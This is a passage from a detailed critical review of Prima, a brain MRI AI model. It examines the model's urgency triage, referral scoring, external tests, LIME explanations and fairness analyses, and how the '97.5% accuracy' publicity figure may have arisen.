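Prima's 92% is the share of patient pairs that it ranked correctly, one diagnosis at a time. Lyu and colleagues cite a diagnostic accuracy of over 94% for expert neuroradiologists, but that figure measures something different. It comes from studies of how often radiologists' readings of whole examinations contained errors or conflicted with a second opinion, and one of those studies covered CT scans.

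Getting a whole examination right is much harder than getting one diagnosis right. A model that was 99% accurate on each of 52 independent labels would get all 52 right for only 59% of patients. To reach 94%, it would need about 99.9% accuracy on each label. This calculation exaggerates the gap, because Prima's labels are not independent and many errors on them would not matter to a doctor, but it shows why 92% and 94% are not nearly equal.

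The team says it aimed to show only that Prima has a foundation of medical knowledge. It places the test at the first stage of a proposed certification process for medical AI, modelled on the training of doctors. A direct comparison with neuroradiologists would require several of them to read a sample of the same scans without seeing the original reports. Biopsies, later scans or a separate panel of experts could then establish which diagnoses were correct.

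## Urgency scores and referral advice

Lyu and colleagues also tested Prima on deciding which study a radiologist should open first and which specialist the patient should see next.

### How Prima ranks urgency

To score urgency, the team trained another three-layer network on the frozen study embedding. It outputs probabilities for normal, medium and high urgency. Its only input is the embedding of the images, so it does not use the clinical history that improved the diagnoses.

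The training loss for each study is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct tier. If a study belongs in the high tier and the network gives 30% to high, 60% to medium and 10% to normal, the loss is 1.20. It would also be 1.20 with 60% for normal and 10% for medium, although that mistake would send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. The team tried two alternative losses that account for the order of the tiers, but the original loss gave the best results overall.

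### Urgency looked up from the diagnosis

The tier treated as correct came from a fixed table that assigns an urgency to each diagnosis. A subdural haematoma counts as high, while an arachnoid cyst or an unremarkable scan gets a lower tier. Clinicians did not judge the urgency of individual cases. That would have been impossible for 221,147 training studies, but a panel could have judged a few hundred from the test year.

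A table like this can't distinguish a new problem from an old one. For example, one patient might have a fresh subdural haematoma pressing on the brain after a fall the day before. Another might have had a haematoma drained two months ago, and a follow-up scan shows a thin remnant, smaller than last time. A neurosurgeon would want to know about the first patient at once but could leave the second until later that day. Both reports mention a subdural haematoma, so if GPT-4 labels both as positive, both patients belong in the high tier.

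If Prima ranked the second patient as medium, the test would count a sensible answer as a mistake. If it ranked both as high, it would be marked correct on both without helping the radiologist choose between them. Old and fresh blood often look different on MRI, so the images contain some of the missing information, but labels from the table don't train the network to use it. Prima also has no earlier scan for comparison.

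Errors in the diagnostic labels also affect the urgency tiers, so an urgent patient could end up in too low a tier if the keyword search missed a haematoma.

The tiers follow from the diagnoses, so the urgency test largely measures again how well Prima diagnoses. A hospital could get a similar ranking by applying its own table to the 52 scores, which would let its doctors decide what counts as urgent.

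### What a correlation of 0.69 leaves open

Prima's priority scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the three tiers (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.70). A correlation of 1 means the scores rise in a straight line with the tiers, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The interval is narrow because the test had over 29,000 studies, but it reflects only chance variation in which patients came for a scan and does not account for any errors in the table.

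The lab's next model does better at triage than leading general-purpose AI models, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026).

The most important number for a hospital is how many urgent studies a tool ranks as normal, and a correlation doesn't measure it. Here are two imaginary tools that each sort the same 1,000 studies into tiers.

| Correct tier | Tool A: normal | Tool A: medium | Tool A: high | Tool B: normal | Tool B: medium | Tool B: high |
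|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (400) | 290 | 110 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Medium (400) | 90 | 240 | 70 | 60 | 280 | 60 |
| High (200) | 0 | 70 | 130 | 20 | 40 | 140 |

Both tools have a correlation of 0.69 when the tiers are coded as 0, 1 and 2. Tool B puts more studies in the correct tier than tool A, 720 against 660, but it sends 20 of the 200 urgent patients to the back of the queue, while tool A sends none.

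The table is a confusion matrix, which counts studies by their correct and predicted tiers. Lyu and colleagues made one for Prima and found that errors between normal and high were the least frequent. That is encouraging, because rating a high-urgency study as normal is the most dangerous error, and rating a normal study as high is the most wasteful. But these errors are also the least frequent for both imaginary tools, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

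A hospital would also want to know what share of urgent cases Prima misses among scans ordered as routine, because it could help most when one of those scans shows something serious. When a doctor already suspects an emergency, the scan is usually near the top of the list anyway. Doctors also tend to look for a fresh bleed with CT, which is faster than MRI, so many patients with a bleed on an MRI will already have a diagnosis.

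### Referral advice

The team trained a similar network to recommend specialists. It gives a separate score for each type of referral, such as vascular neurosurgery, paediatric neurosurgery, stroke neurology or epilepsy, so it can recommend several for one patient. The correct answers again came from the table of diagnoses.

Prima's mean AUROC was 85.1 ± 6.0% for referrals to neurosurgery and 89.1 ± 5.0% for referrals to neurology, both a little below the 90.1% for diagnoses from images alone. By the same rough conversion used for the diagnoses, if each type of referral were wrongly recommended for 10% of the patients who didn't need it, Prima would catch about 58% of the patients who needed a neurosurgery referral and about 68% of those who needed a neurology referral.

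Lyu and colleagues give the example of a patient with newly diagnosed multiple sclerosis, who should see a neuroimmunologist. But the table recommends the same referral for someone who has had the disease for 15 years and probably already has a neurologist. Real referrals also depend on symptoms, earlier treatment and what the patient wants. The figures are therefore best read as a measure of how well Prima recognises the kinds of disease each specialty treats.

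### Seconds of computing and days of waiting

Prima processes a study in under 3 seconds on one GPU. It averaged 0.15 seconds per study when it ran the whole test set in 75 minutes, probably because running many studies together is more efficient. Michigan performed about 80 brain MRIs a day in the test year, so even at 3 seconds each, one GPU could process a day's studies in four minutes.

Turnaround time ends with the radiologist's report, which Prima doesn't write, although Lyu and colleagues call Prima's turnaround time "negligible" in the paper. If Prima scored every scan in 3 seconds but nobody acted on the scores, Michigan's mean wait of over 54 hours would not change.

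*Advanced machine learning in action* (2018) describes an early live test of software that checked 347 routine head CTs for bleeds between January and March 2017 and upgraded suspicious ones to "stat", the label for immediate reading. The software took an average of 2.3 seconds per scan. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the rest after a median of 512 minutes.

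The 512-minute and 19-minute figures come from different patients in the same period, although a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, describes the difference as a reduction. The 512 minutes is still a fair guess at how long the upgraded scans would otherwise have waited, because the software upgraded only about one scan a day, too few to delay the others much.

### Automatic alerts

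In the university's announcement, Hollon says that Prima can automatically alert providers to bleeds and strokes so that they can act quickly. The model can also recommend whom to alert, according to the announcement, and its feedback is available as soon as the patient leaves the scanner. The announcement describes the research as being at an initial stage.

Because the test was offline, no doctor received an alert or treated a patient sooner. The results support only the claim that Prima's scores could be used to build an alert system.

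An alert system built on Prima would need a cut-off for urgency, whereas reordering a list requires only a ranking. Suppose eight of Michigan's 80 daily studies are urgent, and the cut-off catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Doctors would get about six correct alerts and seven false ones a day. They might accept that many false alerts for a possible stroke, but they might also start ignoring the alerts after a few weeks.

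Alerts can work when a team is standing by. The 2026 review cites software that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain on CT. With it, the stroke team heard about a blockage 22 minutes sooner, and the time from hospital arrival to the start of the clot-removal procedure was 23 minutes shorter. Its findings are much easier to turn into an alert than a general urgency score because it looks for one emergency with one well-rehearsed response.

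### Reordering worklists in working hospitals

Most evidence on reordering scans in clinical practice comes from CT scans of the head. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) discusses the best-known early study, by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. In that study, a busy university neuroradiology practice introduced commercial software for detecting bleeds in three phases between September 2017 and March 2019. The software first showed a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked suspicious scans in the worklist. In the last phase, the practice used those marks to change the reading order.

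The pop-up and the marks had no measurable effect on waiting times. With reordering, scans the software flagged waited 12.0 minutes on average and unflagged scans waited 15.5 minutes, after adjustment for queue length. The gap is small, and part of it could come from unflagged scans waiting longer. It was widest for routine orders, which otherwise had low priority.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, also from 2021, found a similar pattern with software from the company Aidoc. Flagged scans had shorter delays among inpatients and outpatients, but the difference for emergency patients was not statistically significant. Flagging scans makes little difference when the queue is already short and every patient in it is urgent.

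The clearest negative result for bleeds comes from a University of Alabama at Birmingham study, in which Cody Savage and colleagues tested Aidoc's software on nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, radiologists were less accurate at detecting bleeds with the software than without it, and the mean turnaround time for scans with a bleed went up. However, Diagnostic Imaging notes that the alerts appeared in a separate window, not integrated with the worklist. The study therefore tested notifying radiologists rather than reordering the worklist, and its result fits O'Neill's first phase.

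Results are more favourable where hospitals have actually reordered scans. At a hospital that moved suspected lung clots to the top of the list, the mean wait for scans that showed a clot was 21.4 minutes, compared with 33.4 minutes before the change, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). The time radiologists spent on each scan hardly changed, at 26.3 and 26.5 minutes. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025), by a team from Seoul, found that radiologists read scans with bleeds earlier in the day's order after their hospital introduced AI, with no loss of accuracy.

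In the Singapore chest X-ray study, Sridharan and colleagues combined reordering with report templates and direct assignment of films to radiologists. Turnaround fell by more than the time saved on writing reports, but the team could not tell how much of the drop came from reordering.

Some reordering needs no image analysis. One health system moved scans up the reading queue if the patient had a clinic visit later the same day. Usable results were then more often ready for the appointment (odds ratio 1.56), according to Radiology Business' *Simple IT tweak fuels same-day radiologist reads and clinic visits*. The comparison is between late 2020 and late 2023, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a hospital considering Prima could try this first, since its computers already hold the appointment times.

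None of these studies tested brain MRI, and most involved waits of minutes or hours. Michigan's MRI waits are much longer and more uneven, so reordering the queue could save some patients days. That is the best argument for Prima as a triage tool, though it is extrapolated from studies of other scans and software.

### Patients moved down the queue

If ten scans take 10 minutes each, moving the last one to the front saves that patient 90 minutes and makes each of the other nine patients wait 10 minutes longer. The total wait is the same, but the change is worthwhile if the patient moved forward has a bleed and the others are well.

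Good triage could make a department's mean turnaround time worse, because scans with serious findings often take longer to read. Suppose nine normal scans take 5 minutes each and one abnormal scan at the end of the queue takes 30. Moving the abnormal scan to the front saves that patient 45 minutes but delays the other nine by 30 minutes each, or 270 minutes in all.

The American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* warns that spending hours on abnormal scans first can delay discharges from the emergency department. Normal scans are often quick to read, but some patients must stay in their beds until the results arrive. The College wants software that also considers turnaround targets and places these scans at sensible points in the queue. Prima's three tiers contain no information about who is waiting for a bed.

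The patients at greatest risk are those whose scans the software wrongly ranks low. In the 2017 test, the software correctly upgraded 60 scans with bleeds, and its sensitivity of 70% implies that it missed about 26 others. Those scans stayed in the routine queue, where the median wait was over eight hours. The software upgraded so few scans that these patients would have waited about as long without it. In a department that moved a quarter of all its scans forward, a patient with a missed bleed could wait longer than without the software.

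False alarms also take up radiologists' time. Of the 94 scans that the software upgraded, 34 had no bleed. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can in some ways "slow radiology down", because radiologists have to check which detections are real.

### Whether faster reading helps patients

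In 2018, Sheba Medical Center near Tel Aviv stopped reading head CTs in order of arrival and began using AI alerts to set the order. AuntMinnie's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) reports that deaths, readmissions and disability all fell afterwards. Its headline is too strong because, as *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (2023) explains, the hospital's comparison was retrospective and not randomised, so better treatment or a different mix of patients could account for some or all of the improvement.

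The strongest evidence so far is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of chest X-rays that Woznitza, Smith and colleagues describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). The team analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had ordered in the areas served by five English hospital trusts. AI read the X-rays every day but moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days.

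Reordering cut the median reporting time from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But patients in both groups waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan. Among the 558 people with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cancers were at similar stages in both groups, and treatment started no sooner with reordering.

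With only 558 cancers, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The estimate for time to CT is more precise, with an interval from 7% shorter to 2% longer. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, and his colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. Woznitza blamed the result on the steps after the report, such as booking the CT and finding a clinic appointment.

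How far this applies to Prima depends on the disease. Thirteen hours is a small part of a 44-day path to a lung cancer diagnosis, but it could decide the outcome for someone with an unsuspected bleed or stroke. A slow-growing brain tumour is closer to the lung cancer case, because the patient still has to wait for a neurosurgeon after the report.

The LungIMPACT team wants an AI flag to automatically trigger the next steps, including the CT booking and specialist referral, before the patient leaves the department. For diseases that progress slowly, Prima's referral advice might therefore be more useful than moving the scan up the worklist, provided a radiologist first confirms the finding and a specialist has a free appointment.

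## Tests on outside data, of explanations and of fairness

Prima's results for diagnosis, urgency and referral all came from Michigan's own patients. Lyu and colleagues also ran the model on public collections of scans, checked which parts of a scan its scores depended on, and compared its detection rates between groups of patients.

### Tumours and strokes in public collections

For the first outside test, the team chose four collections of patients with diseases that Prima already scores. They used the classifier trained in Michigan, without retraining it.

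| Collection | Disease | True positive rate | Missed per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2021 | Glioma in adults | 97.5% | 2 or 3 |
| A public stroke dataset | Acute stroke | 89.8% | 10 |
| NYUMets | Brain metastases | 88.3% | 12 |
| UCSF-BMSR | Brain metastases | 81.7% | 18 |

Lyu and colleagues describe these rates as on par with those in the Michigan test year. This test had an advantage over the Michigan one because its diagnoses came with the collections and so didn't depend on GPT-4's reading of a report.

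The weakest result was on UCSF-BMSR, a collection of scans from patients treated with focused radiation. This may be partly because doctors use that treatment mostly for small tumours.

For these collections, the team reports only the true positive rate, which doesn't measure false alarms. A program that flagged every scan would score 100% on all four. This is a particular problem with outside data, because unfamiliar images can shift a model's scores. The BraTS scans, for example, have the skull digitally removed. If that raised everyone's glioma score, Prima would catch more gliomas and also flag more people without one, but the table would show only the first effect.

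Without new data, the team could have roughly estimated how often the glioma classifier raises false alarms on outside scans by running it on the stroke collection, since few stroke patients also have a glioma.

The lab's later retest of Prima on public scans did include healthy people, but it was zero-shot and therefore harder.

### Autism, dementia and age

The team also tried Prima on tasks outside its 52 diagnoses, to see whether its embeddings contain information it wasn't trained to extract. They kept Prima fixed, turned each public scan into an embedding, and trained a small two-layer network on the embeddings for each task. They split each collection into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

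The team tested Prima on autism using ABIDE, a collection of scans of people with and without the condition. They also tested it on two related diagnoses, Asperger's syndrome and a milder category called PDD-NOS. ABIDE has one sequence per person, so the team used only Prima's sequence transformer. For dementia they used two collections, ADNI and OASIS-1. The baseline for ABIDE and ADNI was a 2024 brain MRI model by Carlo Alberto Barbano and colleagues. The baseline for OASIS-1 came from *MRI Deep Learning-Based Solution for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (Saratxaga, Moya and colleagues, 2021).

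Lyu and colleagues write in the main text that Prima "matched or exceeded" these baselines, but in a figure caption they make the stronger claim that it outperformed them. They show the balanced accuracies in a bar chart without printing the values.

Autism is the harder of the two tests, because radiologists do not normally diagnose it from a scan and the reports did not help Prima with it. Dementia is closer to what Prima had learned. One of the main signs of Alzheimer's disease on MRI is brain shrinkage, which is one of the 52 diagnoses and appears in many of the report summaries.

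Age could also have made the OASIS-1 task easier than it looks. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* describes the collection as 416 people aged 18 to 96, of whom 100 had very mild to moderate Alzheimer's symptoms. All 100 were over 60, but only 96 of the 316 people without dementia were. A program that flagged everyone over 60 would catch all 100 patients and correctly clear 220 of the other 316 people, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%. Lyu and colleagues mention no age limit in their methods. If they used the whole collection, a good score would partly reflect Prima's ability to tell old brains from young ones.

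Prima estimated patients' ages from their brain scans with an average error of 5.6 years. If ages were spread evenly from 0 to 90, always guessing 45 would give an average error of 22.5 years. Lyu and colleagues call Prima's result competitive with existing models and cite one that Vishnu Bashyam and colleagues trained on scans of 14,468 people, but the two models were tested on different people. The age test used scans from Michigan's test year, so it belongs with the internal results.

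Kondepudi and colleagues used a stricter procedure for the lab's next model. In each public collection, they set aside a fifth of the people as a final test set and used only the rest to choose the settings. They also ran the Alzheimer's classifier trained on ADNI, unchanged, on OASIS-1 and a third collection. This is closer to how a hospital would buy a finished tool and use it on its own patients.

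None of these tests amounts to validation at another hospital. That would require running Prima on every brain MRI from some period, including the normal ones, with cut-offs fixed in advance, and counting both missed diagnoses and false alarms. The public collections cover only three kinds of disease from Prima's list, and for autism and dementia the team trained a new classifier on the outside data. The results are useful evidence that Prima can process scans from elsewhere and find large or common lesions in them, but its performance could still drop at other hospitals, as the London model's did. Wider international testing came only with the lab's later models.

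### How LIME finds the important blocks

A model can reach a correct diagnosis from the wrong evidence. For example, it might recognise brain tumours by the hole a surgeon left in the skull, and then do well on returning patients but badly on new ones. The team looked for such problems using LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method that needs no access to a model's inner workings.

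The team applied LIME to one sequence at a time, in five steps:

1. Give Prima a single sequence, divided into its usual blocks.
2. Make 3,000 versions of it, each with a random selection of blocks removed.
3. Run Prima on every version and record its score for one diagnosis.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which blocks remained, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.
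5. Rank the blocks by their weights in the formula and colour the top ones on the scan.

In its usual form, the fit in the fourth step minimises

Σₖ wₖ · (sₖ − c − Σᵢ βᵢ·zₖᵢ)²

Here sₖ is Prima's score for version k, and zₖᵢ is 1 if block i remained in that version and 0 if it was removed. The weight wₖ is larger for versions that resemble the original, and c is a constant. The result for each block is βᵢ, the amount by which its presence raises or lowers the score.

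Removing blocks creates images that no scanner would produce, and many models give erratic results on them. Prima is better suited to the method than most models because the team also removed blocks at random during its training.

The team checked the highlighted blocks against BraTS, a dataset in which experts have outlined each tumour. In 98.0% of cases, at least one of the three top-ranked blocks overlapped the tumour. Three blocks picked at random would have done so 27.8% of the time.

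The top-ranked block overlapped the tumour in 83.2% of cases, compared with 10.2% for a random block. Prima's score clearly depended on the tumour in most patients, but in about one in six, the block that mattered most lay outside the tumour.

The random figure also shows that about a tenth of all blocks touched a tumour, so these tumours were large and the test gives little information about small lesions. If an image covers 24 centimetres, each block is 3 centimetres wide and at least 1.6 centimetres deep, so even a perfect result could only locate a 5-millimetre metastasis to within a block of that size.

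In another check, the team ran LIME twice on the same sequence from a child with a medulloblastoma, a tumour at the back of the brain that had blocked the flow of fluid. The top blocks were at the back of the brain for the tumour diagnosis and in the fluid spaces for the diagnosis of enlarged fluid spaces. This is good evidence that Prima doesn't simply react to whatever looks most abnormal, although it comes from a single case that the team chose to show.

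### A glioma that turned malignant

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the method with three patients: one with a brain abscess, a child whose fluid drain had failed, and one with a slow-growing glioma. Seven years after a surgeon removed part of the glioma, a new scan showed an area that took up contrast, a well-known sign that such a tumour has become aggressive. A biopsy found malignant features. LIME's top blocks on the new scan fell on the area that took up contrast.

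Prima's output for high-grade glioma rose from 0.72 on the earlier scan to 9.35 on the later one. These are logits, the raw values that the classifier converts into scores between 0 and 1, and they correspond to scores of 0.67 and 0.9999. The paper describes the change as a more than tenfold increase, but the ratio of two logits has no clear meaning, because a logit of zero corresponds to a score of 0.5, not to an absence of disease.

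The paper also says that Prima predicted the tumour's transformation. "Recognised" would be more accurate, because the later scan already showed the change. A prediction would have required a high score on a scan taken before the new area appeared. Prima also processed the two scans separately, and the team compared them.

The published examples also include failures. One patient with a severe head injury had several bleeds and areas damaged by poor blood supply. The highlighted blocks located the damage poorly on a sequence that alternated two kinds of diffusion image, and the team attributes this partly to the number of different injuries.

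### Where a model looks and why

LIME can show which blocks a score depended on, but not what Prima detected in them. Suppose the top block for high-grade glioma covers the edge of an old surgical cavity where the tumour has grown back. Prima may have responded to the new tumour or to the cavity, which suggests that the patient once had a glioma. The coloured block would look the same either way, and a doctor who already knows about the tumour would tend to read it as confirmation that Prima had detected it.

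The linear formula can also misrepresent how the blocks work together. Suppose a tumour spans two blocks, either of which is enough for Prima to recognise it, so the score is 4 if at least one block remains and 0 if both are gone. If the four possible versions count equally, the best linear fit gives each block a weight of 2, even though removing either one alone would not change the score. A real sequence also has several hundred blocks, so 3,000 versions provide only a handful per weight, and repeating the analysis could rank the less important blocks differently.

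Kondepudi and colleagues make a related criticism of attention maps, a common alternative that displays how much weight a model gives to each part of an image. They argue that the standard version can't separate where a model looks from why, because a heavily weighted region may count for the diagnosis or against it. Their own method first computes a diagnostic score for every region and only then combines the scores according to their weights:

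total score = Σᵢ (weight of region i × score of region i)

A region that argues against the diagnosis then shows up as a negative contribution.

LIME already avoids this problem, since βᵢ can be positive or negative. Unlike attention maps, it also changes the input and measures the effect, so a large weight is evidence that the block affected the prediction. This makes LIME reasonable for finding gross errors, such as a tumour score that depends on the edge of the image. It gives much weaker support to the paper's conclusion that Prima's predictions are "trustworthy", because a model can use the right part of the image and still give the wrong diagnosis.

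Another limitation is that the team used single sequences, whereas a radiologist would want an explanation of the score for the whole study, in which Prima combines about 25 sequences. A block that matters when Prima has only the FLAIR images may matter far less when it also has the contrast images.

### Detection rates in different groups

For fairness, the team mainly asked whether Prima misses more diagnoses in some groups of patients than in others. Their measure is the true-positive-rate disparity:

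disparity = true positive rate in the group − true positive rate in the whole study population

Suppose Prima catches 90 of every 100 diagnoses in the whole population but 84 of every 100 among patients from rural counties. The disparity would be 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06. The team treated 0.1 as the threshold for a clinically significant difference, so this gap would not count as significant.

That threshold is lenient. A group with a true positive rate of 81% would also pass, even though Prima would miss 19 of every 100 diagnoses in that group, compared with 10 of every 100 in the whole population.

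The team also calculated the mean AUROC for each group.

| Patients grouped by | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| County population | 90% in the smallest counties, 91% to 92% in the others |
| Region | 90% in the Upper Peninsula and in northwest, northeast and southwest Michigan; 91% in the southeast and for patients from other states |
| Day of the scan | 91% on weekdays and weekends, 90% on holidays |
| Race | 91% for white patients, 90% for Black and Asian patients |
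| Sex | 91% for both |
| Age | 91% for under 34, 34 to 61 and over 61 |
| Insurance | 91% for Medicare, Medicaid and private |
| Scanner maker | 92% for GE and Philips, 90% for Siemens |

These differences are small, and most are within the margins of error of 1 or 2 points. The gap between scanner makers is as large as any between groups of people. That gap could matter to a hospital that uses only Siemens machines, though different makers' scanners may also be used on different kinds of patients.

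The disparities in true positive rates were similarly small for region, county population, day of the scan, race, sex, insurance and scanner maker, and none was statistically significant. When the team combined characteristics, such as Black women or men from the Upper Peninsula, the disparities in both true and false positive rates stayed below 0.1.

The one exception was patients aged 34 to 61, for whom the disparity was statistically significant. The test the team describes looks only for groups in which Prima detects less, so it presumably detected less in these patients. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they may have a wider range of diagnoses than children or older people. However, the team had matched the comparison patients by diagnosis, which should have removed most of that effect. The group's AUROC was the same as everyone else's, so Prima's scores may instead run slightly low for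 this group, making a single cut-off for all ages less suitable.

### What samples of 200 patients can miss

To estimate each disparity, the team drew 200 patients at random from the group and 200 with matching diagnoses from the whole population. They drew with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, so the same patient could appear more than once in a sample. They calculated the true positive rate for each sample, repeated the draw 20 times, and tested whether the group's rates tended to be lower than the population's.

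If the true rate is 85% and each patient has one diagnosis to find, chance typically moves the rate in a sample of 200 by about 2.5 points. With only 20 repeats, the test would usually catch a gap of 5 points but often miss one of 1 or 2. Across a health system, a gap of 2 points means 20 more missed diagnoses in every 1,000.

A more serious problem is that the statistical test treats every draw as a new observation, even though repeating the draw adds no new patients. With 2,000 draws instead of 20, almost any difference between the groups would have been significant, however small, so the lack of significance depends partly on the team's choice of 20. Comparing a range of plausible values for each disparity with the 0.1 threshold would have been more informative.

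The samples are also too small to show much about particular diseases. If 5% of a group's patients have a bleed, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and each missed bleed raises the miss rate for bleeds by about 10 points. A rate that pools all diagnoses can be equal across groups even if Prima misses more bleeds and fewer cysts in one of them. The team analysed tumours, strokes and childhood diagnoses separately by sex and found little disparity, but the AUROCs for the childhood diagnoses had margins of error of 7 or 8 points.

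The labels also limit the fairness test, because the true positive rate counts only diagnoses that a radiologist wrote down. If tired radiologists miss more small strokes at weekends, the calculation omits those strokes, and Prima could miss them too without affecting its measured fairness.

### Equal detection and unequal waits

The abstracts of both preprints include claims beyond equal detection. In the first, Lyu and colleagues wrote that Prima could also help reduce inequalities in care, including longer waits for reports among patients with fewer resources. The journal abstract still includes the claim of fairness across groups but not the one about waiting times.

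Dropping it was right, because the study measured how well Prima detects disease in the groups that wait longest, including rural patients, not whether those patients waited less. Equal detection is a necessary first step, because if Prima missed urgent findings more often in rural patients, a worklist based on its scores would push those patients further back.

Whether a fair ranking would shorten rural patients' waits depends on why they wait. Prima should give about the same priority to two patients with the same harmless cyst, one from Detroit and one from the Upper Peninsula. But if scans from the Upper Peninsula go to a smaller group of radiologists with a longer queue, the second patient will still wait longer, even if the scores are fair. Rural patients with urgent findings could gain a great deal, because their waits are longer now. Those with routine findings might wait even longer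 than they do now.

The team could have tested this without changing anyone's care. It already had the turnaround times and Prima's scores, so it could have simulated the queue in Prima's recommended order and compared the resulting waits for rural and urban patients.

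## From preprint to publication, 2025 to February 2026, and the "97.5% accuracy" figure

Hollon's team posted the first version of the Prima paper on the preprint server Research Square on 7 February 2025. They added it to arXiv, another preprint server, in September and revised it there on 16 December. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the paper on 6 February 2026. The university then reported "up to 97.5% accuracy" for Prima in its announcement, a figure that is not in the journal abstract.

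### What changed between the versions

The abstracts show the main changes.

| | February 2025 | December 2025 | Journal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | "1-year, prospective" | 1-year | 1-year |
| Studies in the test | 30K | 30K | 29,431 |
| Mean AUROC | 90.1 ± 5.0% | 92.0 ± 5.5% | 92.0% |
| Lead over other AI models | "by a large margin" | No size given | No size given |
| Prima | "first vision language model" | "first vision language model" | "AI foundation model" |

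The 92.0% figure is for Prima using the patient's clinical history as well as the images. Lyu and colleagues still give 90.1% for the images alone in December, so Prima did not get 2 points better at reading scans during 2025, even though comparing only the abstracts might suggest it did.

The team dropped "prospective" from the abstract but left it in several December figures and captions, including a vertical axis labeled "Prospective AUC".

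The team also became more careful about claiming to be first. In the main text of the first preprint, Lyu and colleagues called Prima the first general-purpose MRI model of its kind. They also believed it was the first vision transformer to perform competitively on the autism and dementia collections. The December version dropped both claims from the main text but kept "first" in the abstract, and the journal version removed it there too. After the London team's preprint of May 2024, any claim to be first depended on how narrowly one defined the category. In the university's announcement, Fromson still calls the technology "first-of-its-kind".

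The change from "vision language model" to "AI foundation model" doesn't reflect a different design. The new label is arguably clearer because many people now expect a vision-language model to answer questions in words, which Prima can't do.

Other changes made the paper more modest. The December discussion cites an accuracy of over 94% for expert neuroradiologists, which the February discussion did not. The December version also adds "only" to the statement that the team aimed to show a foundation of medical knowledge. Peer reviewers may have asked for some of these changes.

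### Where 97.5% might come from

Fromson writes that Prima "detected neurological conditions with up to 97.5% accuracy", without naming a condition, a set of patients or a cut-off. The paper's main result is a mean AUROC, not an accuracy. The figure has at least three possible origins.

The simplest explanation for the 97.5% figure is that someone added the two numbers in the December abstract's "92.0 ± 5.5%". Someone who took the 5.5 for a margin of error could have concluded that Prima's performance reached "up to" 97.5%. But the 5.5 appears to be the spread across the 52 diagnoses, so individual diagnoses can score higher, and the best one reached 99.7%. The sum is also 97.5% only with the abstract's numbers. The main text has 92.1 ± 5.5%, which adds up to 97.6%, and a figure has 92.0 ± 6.0%, which adds up to 98.0%.

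Fromson puts the size of the test at "more than 30,000" studies, which is closer to the "30K" in the preprint abstracts than to the 29,431 in the journal abstract. This slightly supports the explanation, because it suggests that the announcement may draw on an earlier draft of the abstract that still included the ± 5.5%.

The second candidate is Prima's result on BraTS, the public collection of glioma scans, where it flagged 97.53% of the patients. "Detected" and "up to" both fit, since this was the highest of its four results on outside collections. But the figure is a sensitivity for one type of tumour, not an accuracy.

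The figure could also be a real accuracy for a single diagnosis. If we again assume that the scores form two equal bell curves and that the cut-off makes the two error rates equal, an AUROC of 99.7%, Prima's result for high-grade glioma, corresponds to an accuracy of about 97.4%. The figure could have come from the table of classification metrics in the paper's supplement. If so, the announcement's sentence is literally true, but only for Prima's best diagnosis.

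The first explanation seems the most likely because it matches the figure to the decimal and uses the paper's main result. It is still a guess, since a paper with hundreds of percentages will contain some that match by coincidence, as the second candidate shows.

On any of these readings, 97.5% is above Prima's typical performance. By the same approximation, accuracy would be about 84% for a diagnosis with the mean AUROC of 92.0%, and about 71% for arachnoid cysts, which had the lowest AUROC, 78.3%.

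### Why accuracy says little about a rare disease

Even a genuine accuracy of 97.5% could be a poor result for a rare condition. Dandy-Walker malformation appears in only 0.15% of studies, so a program that always answered "no" would be 99.85% accurate, with about 45 mistakes in the test year. A model with 97.5% accuracy would make about 736 mistakes, but it could be far more useful because it might find some of the patients the program would miss.

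A doctor who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the result for Dandy-Walker malformation is about 1.3%. The next table applies the formula to a year of Michigan's scans and adds a condition that affects 10% of patients.

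| Condition | Sensitivity and specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged patients who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandy-Walker, 45 cases | 90% | 40 | 2,939 | 1.3% |
| Dandy-Walker, 45 cases | 97.5% | 44 | 735 | 5.6% |
| Common condition, 2,943 cases | 90% | 2,649 | 2,649 | 50% |
| Common condition, 2,943 cases | 97.5% | 2,869 | 662 | 81% |

The model is 97.5% accurate in both the second and fourth rows. Four out of five of its alarms are correct for the common condition, compared with about one in 18 for the rare one.

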